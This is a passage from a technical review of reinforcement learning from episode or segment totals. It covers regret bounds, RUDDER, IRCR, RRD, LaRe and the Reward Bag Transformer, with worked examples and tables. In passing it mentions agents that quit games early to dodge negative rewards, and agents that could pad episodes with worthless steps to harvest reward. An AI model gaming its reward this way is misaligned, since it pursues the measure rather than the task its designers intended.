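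This result is about an upper bound, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments. One might, because the formula counts every segment as if its rewards could all be at the maximum. A long, uneventful stretch of driving may have rewards that sum to near zero, where a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is informative, but the formula counts it the same as an equally long stretch of excellent driving. In the simulations, equal segments did best, and regret generally rose as the segments became more uneven. But each experiment used the same boundaries in every episode, so the simulations don't show whether boundaries that follow the content would help.

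The model also assumes that the judge is equally reliable wherever the cuts fall. If people judge whole manoeuvres, such as parking, more consistently, it could be worth cutting where each manoeuvre starts and ends, even though the segments would vary in length.

### One judgement per episode

In the earlier paper *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that gets one thumb up or down per episode and tries to get as many thumbs up as possible. Du and colleagues' agent instead tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, and uses thumbs only as evidence about those rewards.

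Maximising expected reward and maximising the chance of a thumbs up can require different behaviour. Suppose an agent near the end of an episode can either stop or take a gamble that adds 4 points or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The gamble adds 1 point on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward always takes it. If the agent has 4 points, stopping gives it a 98% chance of a thumbs up and gambling only 94%. If it has −4 points, stopping gives it a 2% chance and gambling 25%. An agent that maximises its chance of a thumbs up should therefore stop when ahead and gamble when behind. Its best action depends on the points it has collected so far, even if the current state is the same.

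The regret bound of Chatterji and colleagues already contained a term that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores, for the same reason as in SegBiTS. Du and colleagues added a proof that such a term is unavoidable for their own goal. The earlier model is more general in one respect, because it does not require a Markovian step reward. The probability of a thumbs up can depend on any known features of the whole trajectory, such as its worst moment and its last, so the model could represent a judge who follows the peak-end rule. However, Chatterji and colleagues' general algorithm may be impractical to run, and their efficient version requires features that add up over the steps.

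*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms for learning from one total score per episode when the effects of actions are known. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes if the step scores follow fixed probabilities, and with the square root if an adversary can change the scores between episodes. The adversarial case would cover a judge whose standards drift, as long as every judgement is still a sum of step scores.

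All these agents can see which states they passed through. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) studied an agent that knows its policy and receives the total reward but never sees its states or actions. With A actions and k possible states at each step, their algorithm has a regret of roughly (Ak)^H √T after T episodes. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than about A^(H/2) √T in the worst case.

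One hard example works like a combination lock. At every step, one action keeps the agent on the right path, and any other action takes it off the path for good. An agent that stays on the path to the end has a slightly better than even chance of a reward, and any other agent has exactly an even chance. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million combinations, and all the wrong ones give the same chance of a reward. An agent that could see its states would know at which step it had left the path, and could correct that step alone. Keeping a record of the steps can therefore help much more than collecting extra totals.

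Zhuo and colleagues found a milder case, which they call ordered. Suppose a seller offers k tickets to H customers in turn, so the number of tickets left can only fall. The regret grows roughly as (HA)^k √T, which is exponential in the number of tickets but not in the number of customers. In simulations of a similar selection problem, a standard algorithm that was given every state and reward had the lowest regret, and the algorithm that used the ordering did better than the general one.

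### Would human judges follow these rules?

The theory assumes that judges add up Markovian step rewards, and human judges are more likely to break this assumption than any of the others. If they do, the way an episode is divided can change what the agent learns as well as how fast it learns. The discussion of the peak-end rule compared two six-moment episodes, one with scores of 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3 and one with scores of 2 throughout. A peak-end judge who sees each episode whole prefers the uneven one by 4 to 2. If the same judge scores each episode two moments at a time and the reward model adds the three scores, the steady one wins by 6 to 5.5. Under the theory, changing the number of segments could never reverse a preference.

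The exponential penalty for long segments also assumes that the judge adds up the rewards for each step. A steady, slightly good drive would then be almost certain to get a thumbs up if it lasted long enough, which duration neglect makes doubtful. The judge may instead respond to the average reward per step. The average never exceeds r_max, so it doesn't drift towards the flat ends of the logistic curve as segments get longer. For 20 steps that each earn 1, the error in the estimated total is then about 45/√N if the steps are judged as one segment and 10/√N if each is judged separately. Short segments still help, because a single step changes the average of a long segment only slightly, but they reduce the error by a factor of 4.5 instead of more than 2,000.

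The exact position and steepness of the sigmoid matter less. If a judge responds twice as strongly to reward, the fitted rewards double and the best policy stays the same. A stricter judge, for whom a segment's rewards must sum to 3 before thumbs up is as likely as thumbs down, lowers the fitted reward of every step by the same amount. This is harmless when all segments and all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, it may do so to avoid the lower rewards, like the agents that quit games to avoid negative rewards.

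For totals, the crucial assumption is that the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the length of the segment. This is reasonable if the noise comes from the steps themselves, but raters also make errors through inattention or rounding, and these may be about as large for a short clip as for a long one. If every rating has a typical error of one point, adding up 20 ratings gives an error of about 4.5 points, while a single rating of the whole episode has an error of only one, so the single rating would be better for learning the total. If people lose track of long episodes and their errors grow faster than the theory assumes, shorter segments would be better. A fixed rating scale can also flatten differences at its ends, much as the sigmoid does. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, a very bad drive and a disastrous one may both get 0.

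None of these papers measured how human error changes with clip length. A simple test would be to have people rate clips of several lengths twice, some weeks apart, and see how far the two ratings of each clip differ.

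## Dividing an episode's total among its steps: RUDDER, IRCR and RRD

Researchers tested the algorithms with regret guarantees on problems with at most a few dozen states. A simulated walking robot or a video game has far too many states for a table of rewards. For such problems, other researchers developed reward redistribution, which turns an episode's total into a reward for every step and trains the agent on those rewards with an ordinary algorithm.

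Redistribution is one answer to the credit assignment problem of working out which steps account for a score. For example, a car might make a trip in three steps. It takes a quick or slow road, crosses a bridge, and parks neatly or badly. The quick road is worth 4 points, neat parking is worth 2, and everything else is worth 0, but the judge gives only the total. A car that took the quick road and parked badly gets 4 points, and the total alone doesn't show which choice to change.

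The simplest approach gives the whole total to the last step and 0 to every other step. Standard algorithms perform poorly when rewards are delayed like this. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, trained two simulated robots that received their accumulated reward only every k steps, and performance got steadily worse as k increased.

### Why an exact split keeps the ranking of policies

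Let G(τ) be the total for trajectory τ, and let r′ₜ(τ) be the reward that a split gives to step t. If the step rewards add up to G(τ) for every trajectory, then the average return of any policy π is

Σ P(τ | π) · [r′₁(τ) + … + r′_T(τ)]
= Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

where the sums run over all trajectories and P(τ | π) is the probability that the policy produces τ. Dividing the total differently doesn't change these probabilities, so every policy keeps its average return and the ranking of policies stays the same. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, built their method on this result.

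The proof doesn't need the additive assumption. The reward for a step may depend on the whole trajectory, so G could be a peak-end score. Methods that require Markovian step rewards are more restricted, since these rewards may be unable to match every total.

The proof holds only if rewards count equally whenever they arrive. Many algorithms discount later rewards, for example by 1% per step, which makes a reward 100 steps away worth 37% of an immediate one. With discounting, moving points from the end of an episode to the beginning changes what the agent maximises. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume no discounting, but the robot experiments with the two later methods, IRCR and RRD, used a 1% discount.

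### Why the split affects the speed of learning

Suppose an agent chooses between two first actions, one of which adds 1 point to the total and the other nothing, and each of the 19 later steps adds or subtracts 1 point at random. If the agent receives only the total at the end, it has to detect a 1-point difference between totals that vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4. It would need to try each first action about 150 times to estimate that difference with a standard error of half a point. If it receives each step's contribution at that step, one try of each first action is enough.

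The agent still has to learn that split from the same noisy totals. But it has a record of the later steps, and a model can use that record to account for most of the noise.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a split optimal if the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. An action's value is then just its immediate reward, which the agent can estimate by averaging. They proved that a split has this property when the average reward for each step is

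Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q(s, a) is the total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, if it continues with its current policy. In other words, each step should earn the change it makes to the expected total.

### RUDDER: crediting changes in a prediction

RUDDER estimates these changes with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. The network learns to predict the episode's total after every step, and each step's reward is the new prediction minus the previous one.

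Suppose the car has made all four possible trips equally often, with totals of 6, 4, 2 and 0. After the quick road, an accurate network predicts 5, the average of 6 and 4. The bridge leaves the prediction at 5, and bad parking lowers it to 4. If the prediction starts at zero, the three steps earn 5, 0 and −1, which add up to the correct total of 4. The slow road would have earned 1, so the roads differ by 4 points, which is the correct difference.

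The predictions are imperfect, so RUDDER adds a final reward equal to the true total minus the last prediction, which makes the totals match. A network that predicts poorly doesn't change which policy is best, but it leaves much of the reward at the end of the episode, where it was before.

A network can also predict the total accurately and still credit the wrong step. Suppose an agent picks up a key early in an episode and needs it to open a door at the end. If every later state shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict success from the last state alone, and picking up the key gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues address this by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network has to remember that step to predict the total.

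One of their artificial tasks resembles the example with 19 random steps. The first action determines the average total, and chance events add a lot of noise. The table shows the average number of episodes, across 100 trials, that each method needed to solve the task.

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo (averaging whole totals) | 10,921 | 50,464 |
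| Q-learning (passing estimates back from later steps) | 66,141 | 383,422 |

The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran PPO, a standard algorithm, with and without RUDDER, three times per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. In Bowling, where points arrive long after the throw, RUDDER raised the score from 56 to 192. In Hero, it lowered the score from 32,383 to 15,068, and the researchers found that the network had assigned reward to irrelevant events. In these games, the agent relied on the redistributed rewards only to the extent that the network's predictions were accurate, so the exact guarantee didn't apply.

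### IRCR: averaging past totals

Gangwani and colleagues showed that a much simpler rule can work without a second neural network. Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), first rescales the totals of past trajectories so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then rewards each state-action pair with the average rescaled total of all the past trajectories that included that pair.

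In the car example, trips on the quick road averaged 5 points, trips over the bridge 3, and trips that ended with bad parking 2. Dividing by the best total, 6, gives rewards of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.33. These add up to 1.67, but the rescaled total for this trip is 0.67. IRCR therefore doesn't preserve totals, and the proof about rankings doesn't cover it. The ranking is still correct here because the quick road gets 0.67 more than the slow one and neat parking gets 0.33 more than bad parking, which is the correct ratio of two to one.

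That depends on the car having tried all four trips equally often. Suppose that in 20 trips it combined the quick road with neat parking nine times, the slow road with bad parking nine times, and each of the other two pairings once. Before rescaling, IRCR would score neat parking 5.2 points higher than bad parking, although the true difference is 2, because neat parking usually followed the quick road and so gets some of its credit. A least-squares fit to the same 20 totals would recover both the road and parking differences exactly.

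A second weakness is that IRCR's rewards are never negative, so an agent that can make an episode longer can collect more reward by doing so, even if the extra steps are worthless.

Gangwani and colleagues first tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid. After 150 moves, the agent received a score that depended only on its final distance from the goal. Over 15,000 episodes, the method produced sensible rewards along the route from start to goal, and the agent learned faster than one that received its score at the end. The rewards in distant corners remained inaccurate, but the agent did not need to go there.

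They then tested IRCR on walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, again with the whole reward at the end. A robot almost never repeats exactly the same state and action, so each step gets the rescaled total of its own trajectory, and the network that estimates action values averages across similar steps. In five runs per task, IRCR learned faster than the alternatives on every task, while the same algorithm without redistribution learned nothing useful.

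An even split probably suits these tasks. A robot that runs well tends to do so throughout the episode, so the total is a good indication of how well each step went. The car's trip, by contrast, combined a good step with a bad one.

### RRD: least squares on a random sample of steps

The least-squares method that Efroni and colleagues analysed can separate good steps from bad ones, but with a neural network it has to process every step of a trajectory to use a single total. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduced this cost by sampling. Their method, RRD, picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. It trains the reward model to minimise the average of

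( R(τ) − (T/K) · Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) )²

where R(τ) is the judge's total and the sum covers only the sampled steps.

The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the sample, and squaring the error penalises this variation. The true rewards for the car's trip are 4, 0 and 0. If two steps are sampled, multiplying their sum by 3/2 gives an estimate of 6 when the sample includes the road and 0 when it doesn't. The average over the three possible samples is 4, the true total, but the average squared error is 8. Three equal rewards of 4/3 would give an estimate of 4 for every sample, with no error.

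Ren and colleagues proved that the loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus the average, over trajectories, of

T² · Var(r) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where Var(r) is the variance of the predicted rewards within a trajectory. This term favours even splits. It disappears when K = T, which leaves plain least squares. When K = 1, the best reward for a step is the average total of the trajectories that contain it, divided by T, which is IRCR without its rescaling. For a trajectory of 1,000 steps, raising K from 1 to 64 reduces the weight on T² · Var(r) from 1 to about 0.015.

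If RRD samples two steps from each of the four equally common trips, the best fit assigns 2.33, 1 and 0.33 to the car's three steps.

| | True reward | RUDDER | IRCR | RRD (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick road | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bad parking | 0 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Quick road minus slow road | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Neat parking minus bad parking | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

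RRD's step rewards don't quite add up to the episode's total, because they match it only as closely as RRD's fit allows. All three methods still rank the four trips correctly, so preserving totals is enough to keep the ranking but isn't always necessary.

The pull towards even splits is useful because the totals usually don't determine the split, as with the drivers who always signalled before changing lanes. When each total covers thousands of steps, a neural network can fit the totals with many different splits, some of which are of little use for training.

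The experiments support this explanation. Ren and colleagues tested the methods on MuJoCo robots, with 30 runs per task, episodes of up to 1,000 steps and samples of 64 steps. RRD generally learned faster than both IRCR and RUDDER and ended with better policies. When they subtracted the variance term from the loss, performance fell in most tasks. They also tried sample sizes from 1 to 128 and found that larger samples generally did better, but going beyond 64 made a clear difference only for HalfCheetah, the robot with the longest episodes on average. On four Atari games, with five runs each, RRD did best on three and IRCR on the fourth, Road Runner.

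### LaRe: a language model chooses what to measure

RUDDER, IRCR and RRD start with no knowledge of the task. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, add some by having a language model, GPT-4o, write part of the reward model. Their method, LaRe, has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and of the numbers that make up a state. It writes several versions of a program that scores a step on a few aspects of performance, then combines them into an improved version.
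2. LaRe runs the program on sample states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works.
3. A small neural network turns the scores into one reward per step. It learns by least squares, so that the rewards for an episode add up to the total.

For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, the program measured height, safe control and stability, among other things. It reduced a state of 376 numbers to between five and six scores on average. The scores had an average correlation of 0.49 with the simulator's true step rewards, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers. In a game of predators and prey, the correlation rose only from 0.01 to 0.12. Without the error check, at most 40% of the programs ran in any of four tasks, although newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

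LaRe resembles the linear methods that describe each step by d known features, except that a language model picks the features. Qu and colleagues proved a regret bound in which the number of distinct combinations of scores replaces the larger number of state-action pairs. The proof assumes that the scores contain everything the true reward depends on. If the judge cares about noise but the program doesn't measure it, the network can't give noise its proper weight.

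In the experiments, LaRe beat RRD and several other methods, including one from *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) that cuts trajectories at random points. In some tasks it also beat an agent trained on the simulator's true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to aspects such as stability, which the simulator's formula leaves out. But they measured success by the simulator's totals, so the result shows that other rewards can be easier to learn from than the true ones, not that LaRe found a better definition of the task.

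### Exploring where reward models disagree

Two reward models can fit the same episode totals but divide them differently among the steps. Where they disagree, the data do not determine the division, and an agent can look for episodes that would.

Gao, Meng and Blanchet (2026) test this idea in *Seeking Disagreement*, a project report for a Stanford course. They fit a flexible model, which learns a separate reward for each state and action, alongside simpler models that assume some structure, such as a linear formula. The agent plans with a weighted mixture of the models that favours whichever seems most reliable for each state and action. Where a simple model seems best, the agent receives a bonus for exploring actions on which that model disagrees with the flexible one.

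Their clearest test is an artificial advertising problem with ten states and three actions, in which the agent sees only a noisy total for each block of seven steps. Over 20 runs, average regret was 195 with the flexible model alone and 536 with Q-learning that received the total at the end of each block. Adding the simple models reduced regret to 116 when the agent explored according to estimated error and to 118 when it explored according to disagreement. Exploring by disagreement therefore didn't help the agent earn more, but it roughly halved the mean squared error of the estimated step rewards, from 0.0028 to 0.0015. This could matter to someone who wants to reuse or check the rewards.

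Gao and colleagues also tried labels that were not sums. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the label was the patient's condition after five steps, and in a maze it was whether the agent had reached the goal. Fitting step rewards that add up to these labels still worked better than leaving the label at the end, although the maze results were noisy. The researchers treat the fitted numbers as aids to learning, not as true rewards.

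### Where the totals come from

In the main robot experiments with IRCR, RRD and LaRe, the simulator computed a reward for each step, but the researchers hid these rewards from the agent and revealed only their exact sum at the end of the episode. They did the same with game points in the Atari experiments. No people gave feedback, so the totals were free of errors a human judge might make, such as forgetting the beginning of an episode or giving extra weight to its end. Later work applied some of these methods to segments, to scores that are not sums and to people's ratings of conversations.

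Ren and colleagues say their additive model suits objectives such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes or the number of products a factory makes. A program or an instrument could measure all of these step by step, so designers have the least need for a human judge in these cases.

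## Scores for stretches of a trajectory: the Reward Bag Transformer

IRCR, RRD and LaRe start from a single total per episode. Tang and colleagues developed the Reward Bag Transformer (RBT) for scores that cover stretches of any length. They intended it to work even when the judge doesn't score a stretch by adding up its steps.

### A decision process with bagged rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the probabilities of starting in each state, and a reward for every state-action pair. Tang and colleagues define a bagged-reward decision process by replacing these rewards with a function R that gives one number to each bag B, an unbroken run of steps.

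It also needs a partition function G, which takes a trajectory and returns its bags. For a drive, G might make a cut wherever one manoeuvre ends and the next begins. The agent tries to maximise the average of

R(B₁) + R(B₂) + … + R(B_k)

where B₁ to B_k are the bags that G returns. The environment supplies G, so the agent can't choose where to cut.

Under the definition, R can combine the steps in a bag in any way, such as a sum or a peak-end score. If R isn't a sum, G partly determines which behaviour is best. For example, the peak-end judge preferred one episode when seeing it whole and the other when scoring it two moments at a time.

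### How the model assigns rewards

A transformer is a neural network in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from other positions. RBT starts with a causal transformer, which reads the states and actions in order and summarizes each step using that step and the ones before it. The model uses each summary to predict the next state and to assign a reward.

The network predicts the next state from the past alone, since it could copy the next state if it had access to it. An additional attention layer predicts the reward using both earlier and later steps, because later steps can change what an earlier one contributed to the score. For example, sudden braking may look like a fault until later steps show a child running into the road.

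For each step t, the attention layer computes a single number vₜ, called the value, and two lists of d numbers, the query qₜ and the key kₜ. The reward for step t is a weighted average of the values of all M steps in the input:

r̂ₜ = wₜ₁v₁ + wₜ₂v₂ + … + wₜ_M v_M

The weight wₜⱼ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d), and the weights for each step add up to 1. Training adjusts the queries and keys, and so determines which steps influence each other's rewards.

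### Two losses and a loop

The reward loss for a bag is the squared difference between its score and the sum of its predicted rewards:

( r̂ᵢ + … + r̂ᵢ₊ₙ₋₁ − R(B) )²

for a bag of n steps that starts at step i. The second loss is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. RBT minimises the average reward loss plus β times the average state loss, where β is a positive constant. The state loss needs no judge, so the model can learn from every step how the environment works.

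Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent completes an episode, and the program stores the trajectory with its bags and their scores.
2. RBT trains on samples of the stored trajectories.
3. The updated model assigns new rewards to the stored steps.
4. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), improves the policy using these rewards.

Relabelling is necessary because each update changes the rewards the model would give old steps. In the experiments, the reward model trained on 10,000 steps before policy learning began, and then for ten more rounds after each new trajectory.

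The reward loss trains the step rewards to add up to the bag's score, although the definition allows any bag score. RBT can still fit a judge who doesn't add up the worth of each step, because its reward for a step can depend on the rest of the bag. Suppose a judge scores a three-step clip by its best moment, and the moments are worth 0, 5 and 1. The model can match the score of 5 if it sets each value to a third of the moment's worth and every step puts all its weight on the best moment. Each step then gets a reward of 5/3, so the rewards add up to 5, but the worst moment gets as much credit as the best.

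### What Theorem 1 guarantees

If the step rewards in every bag add up to the bag's score, the step rewards and the bag scores have the same best policies (Theorem 1 in the paper). The proof is the argument for whole episodes, applied to each bag.

Many splits meet this condition. If a three-step bag scores 6, the steps could earn 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 6, or 100, −100 and 6. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the score evenly or giving it all to the last step would satisfy the theorem. They reject both because they expect the agent to learn more slowly from them. The theorem therefore justifies making the rewards add up to the bag's score, but the argument for RBT's particular split depends on the experiments.

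The proof also ignores discounting, which matters much less when bags are short. With a discount of 1% per step, moving a point of reward from the last step of a bag to the first raises its weight by 4% in a five-step bag and multiplies it by about 150 in a 500-step bag.

A more serious problem arises when a step's reward depends on other steps in the bag. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example that shows why. In concrete terms, suppose a robot starts in the left or the right room with equal probability, then walks into a hall with two exits. Both steps belong to one bag, which scores 1 if the robot leaves on the side opposite its starting room.

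| Starting room | Leaves left | Leaves right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |

No Markovian rewards can match these scores. The first row requires leaving right to earn one point more than leaving left, and the second row requires the reverse. The best additive fit predicts ½ for all four bags, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer either exit.

Rewards that depend on the whole bag can match the scores, for example by giving half of each score to each step. Leaving right then earns ½ if the robot came from the left room and 0 if it came from the right. But the relabelled problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, because the reward for leaving the hall depends on the starting room. An agent that sees only the hall averages half a point per episode whatever it does, while one that remembers its starting room can always earn 1.

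Theorem 1 writes the step reward as r̂(s, a), a function of the current state and action alone. The theorem is correct as written, but no rewards of this form satisfy its condition in this example. Rewards that also depend on the rest of the bag can easily satisfy the condition, but then a standard algorithm that chooses actions based only on the current state may be unable to find the best policy. Neither problem arises when the judge adds up Markovian rewards, and Han and colleagues note that the best policy then needs only the current state.

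Stored experience can also mislead the current policy when rewards depend on something the state doesn't record. Suppose overtaking is worth 1 after a mirror check and −1 without one, and the state doesn't include the check. If most stored drives come from an early policy that never checked, overtaking will have a negative average reward. The current policy may then learn to avoid overtaking even if it checks every time. RBT's two-way attention can create the same problem with later steps, because the stored reward for an action may depend on what an old policy did next.

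Han and colleagues deal with this by estimating the value of the whole segment so far. Their method, HC, splits the estimate into one part for the history and another for the current step, and only the second guides the policy. They restrict it to cases where the past never changes which continuation is better. This excludes the robot in the hall and a judge who scores a clip by its best moment. After a moment worth 5, such a judge gives the same score to continuations that peak at 3 and at 4, but without that moment the judge prefers the one that peaks at 4.

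Another solution is to include earlier events in the agent's state. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, study a health app that decides five times a day whether to suggest some activity, and receives one daily score for the user's commitment to being active. They use a causal diagram drawn by experts to choose which earlier events to include, without assuming that the daily score is a sum or dividing it among the decisions.

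### The effect of bag length

Tang and colleagues tested RBT on ten simulated control tasks, including four with MuJoCo robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d). As in the tests of IRCR and RRD, the agent received only sums of the simulator's step rewards, in this case one sum per bag. Each bag held 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps, or the whole trajectory of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers ran each setting six times, with a million steps per run.

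They compared RBT with SAC trained directly on the bag scores, with HC, with two methods designed for rare rewards, and with versions of IRCR and RRD that treat each bag as a separate trajectory. SAC got worse as bags grew longer. IRCR and RRD generally did better than SAC, but their results varied a lot between runs. HC did well only with short bags. RBT had the best results across the tasks and bag lengths, and with short bags it came close to the performance of an agent that received the true reward at every step.

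Another experiment varied bag lengths within an episode, with three runs per setting. The table shows the average return with shorter bags (25 to 200 steps), then with longer ones (100 to 500 steps).

| Robot | IRCR | RRD | RBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 269 → 215 | 2,662 → 2,601 | 5,360 → 4,898 |
| Hopper | 3,275 → 3,016 | 2,509 → 3,090 | 3,433 → 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,480 → 5,944 | 10,383 → 8,591 | 11,074 → 10,881 |
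| Walker2d | 3,840 → 3,398 | 3,999 → 4,221 | 5,198 → 4,979 |

RBT lost at most 9% with the longer bags, while IRCR lost 43% on HalfCheetah. RRD improved on two robots, possibly by chance, since there were only three runs and its results varied widely.

The regret bounds for totals hardly depend on segment length, but they apply to long runs of algorithms that explore carefully, on problems with a table of rewards or a few known features. They are consistent with the losses here, where a neural network had to learn from a limited number of scores. A million steps provide 200,000 scores if each bag has five steps, but only about 1,000 if each bag is a full-length trajectory.

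Tang and colleagues also report how well RBT fitted the bag scores on Ant. The reward loss per trajectory rose from 0.078 with five-step bags to 6.2 with whole trajectories. Much of this increase comes from squaring the summed error in each bag. If every step in a 100-step trajectory has the same error e, bags of five give a total loss of 20 × (5e)² = 500e², while bags of 50 give 2 × (50e)² = 5,000e². When the researchers divided each bag's loss by the square of its length, the shortest bags had the highest loss.

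That doesn't show that RBT split long bags as accurately as short ones. The adjusted loss measures the average error in a bag, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If errors at different steps were independent, the loss should have been 200 times smaller for 1,000-step bags than for five-step bags, but it was only 2.5 times smaller.

The most direct evidence about the split comes from a trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, with bags of 100 steps. Tang and colleagues examined one trajectory and found that RBT's rewards closely followed the rise and fall of the simulator's hidden rewards. They were highest when the robot's foot was on the ground and it was ready to leap forward. This is encouraging, but it is only one trajectory from one task.

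### Bags with gaps and overlaps

People may skip parts of a drive or score overlapping clips. Tang and colleagues simulated this in two settings. Bags had 25 to 200 steps in the narrow setting, with gaps or overlaps of up to 10 steps, and 100 to 200 steps in the broad setting, with gaps or overlaps of up to 40. The table gives average returns over six runs.

| Setting | Robot | SAC | IRCR | RRD | RBT |
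|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ant | 1 | 369 | 2,272 | 5,122 |
| Narrow | Hopper | 318 | 3,353 | 2,184 | 3,500 |
| Narrow | HalfCheetah | 788 | 10,854 | 9,710 | 11,282 |
| Narrow | Walker2d | 193 | 4,145 | 3,537 | 4,983 |
| Broad | Ant | −3 | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Broad | Hopper | 329 | 3,296 | 1,102 | 3,500 |
| Broad | HalfCheetah | 44 | 9,158 | 4,199 | 10,837 |
| Broad | Walker2d | 176 | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |

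RBT's lead was very large on Ant but small on Hopper, where IRCR reached about 95% of RBT's return. IRCR beat RRD in six of the eight rows, whereas RRD usually beat IRCR in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. The difference may come from how Tang and colleagues adapted the two methods to bags, so the size of RBT's lead over RRD is uncertain. IRCR's average on Ant is 368.69 in both settings, which could be a copying error.

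Theorem 1 doesn't cover bags with gaps or overlaps between them. A step in a gap counts towards no bag, and a step in an overlap counts towards two, so the bag scores no longer add up to the trajectory's total. RBT still did well, probably because it had learned from the scored steps how much reward to assign to similar unscored steps.

### Why the attention layer helps

Tang and colleagues tested which parts of RBT mattered by removing the two-way attention layer, the next-state prediction, or both. The full model did best, and the version without either part did worst. Removing the attention layer was especially harmful on Ant and HalfCheetah. The researchers attribute the layer's benefit to better use of context.

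I doubt this explanation, because the main experiments gave the layer little context to use. The simulator's reward for a step depends essentially on the current state and action, and each bag score was a plain sum. The layer may instead have helped by smoothing the rewards. Each reward is a weighted average of values, so the rewards tend to vary less than the values. RRD benefited from a similar pull towards even splits. Tang and colleagues did not test this possibility.

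On Ant, they also varied how many steps the model read at once. The best setting used windows of 100 and 500 steps, one for training and the other for relabelling, but the paper is inconsistent about which was which. Both windows are shorter than a full trajectory of 1,000 steps, so when each trajectory had only one score, the model could not use the whole bag as context when assigning rewards.

### Scores that are not sums

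An appendix tests three other rules for computing a bag's score from its step rewards:

- **Sum Square** squares each reward, keeping its sign, and adds up the results.
- **Square Sum** adds up the rewards and squares the total, keeping its sign.
- **Max** gives much more weight to the highest rewards.

The two six-moment episodes from the discussion of the peak-end rule show how these rules differ. The steady episode has 2 at every moment, and the uneven one has 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 3. The plain sum ranks the steady episode higher, by 12 to 8, and so does Square Sum, by 144 to 64. Sum Square ranks the uneven episode higher, by 34 to 24. Max does too if the weighting is sharp enough, because the best moment is worth 5 in the uneven episode and only 2 in the steady one.

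RBT beat the other methods in most tasks under all three rules. It did well under Sum Square even with long bags, but its results under Square Sum fell slightly as bags got longer. It also learned under Max. Methods that assume a bag's reward is a sum did much worse than before, and HC, which doesn't assume this, again did well only with short bags.

Sum Square is still a sum, so an additive model can match every bag exactly by learning |r| · r in place of each step's reward r. RBT's lead under this rule therefore doesn't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the older methods depend heavily on scores being sums. The lead must have another cause, such as RBT being better at fitting large differences between steps.

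Square Sum and Max are real departures from addition. Under Square Sum, a step worth 1 adds 1 point to a bag whose other steps are worth 0, but 3 points if one of those other steps is also worth 1. When an episode has several bags, the rule also favors uneven performance, since bag totals of 3 and 1 score 10 together, while totals of 2 and 2 score 8. RBT's results on these rules suggest that it can handle some scores that aren't sums. Tang and colleagues later designed a separate model for such scores.

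In two further tasks, each episode received one score, 1 for success or 0 for failure. RBT averaged 972 at catching a ball in a cup, compared with 848 for the best alternative. It averaged 736 at moving an arm to a target, compared with 664 for the best alternative, but results varied so much between runs that this lead could be due to chance.

### Cost, boundaries and human judges

Training took 22 hours with RBT, 21 with RRD, 30 with HC and one with IRCR. RBT spent most of that time relabelling stored steps, and Tang and colleagues suggest relabelling only the most informative ones. For a task like Hopper, where IRCR did almost as well, RBT's extra 21 hours may not be worthwhile.

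RBT also requires the start and end of each bag as input. These boundaries are sometimes easy to set. For example, *EBaReT* (2025), a method for automated bidding on online advertisements, divides each day into time intervals and treats each interval as a bag. The boundaries are harder to set when a passenger says that "the last bit" of a drive was uncomfortable. Tang and colleagues propose that future models could infer them from the data.

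They trained and tested each reward model in a single environment, so it is unclear whether a model trained in one would work in another. They also say that handling incomplete observations and hard-to-explore tasks remains a challenge for later work.

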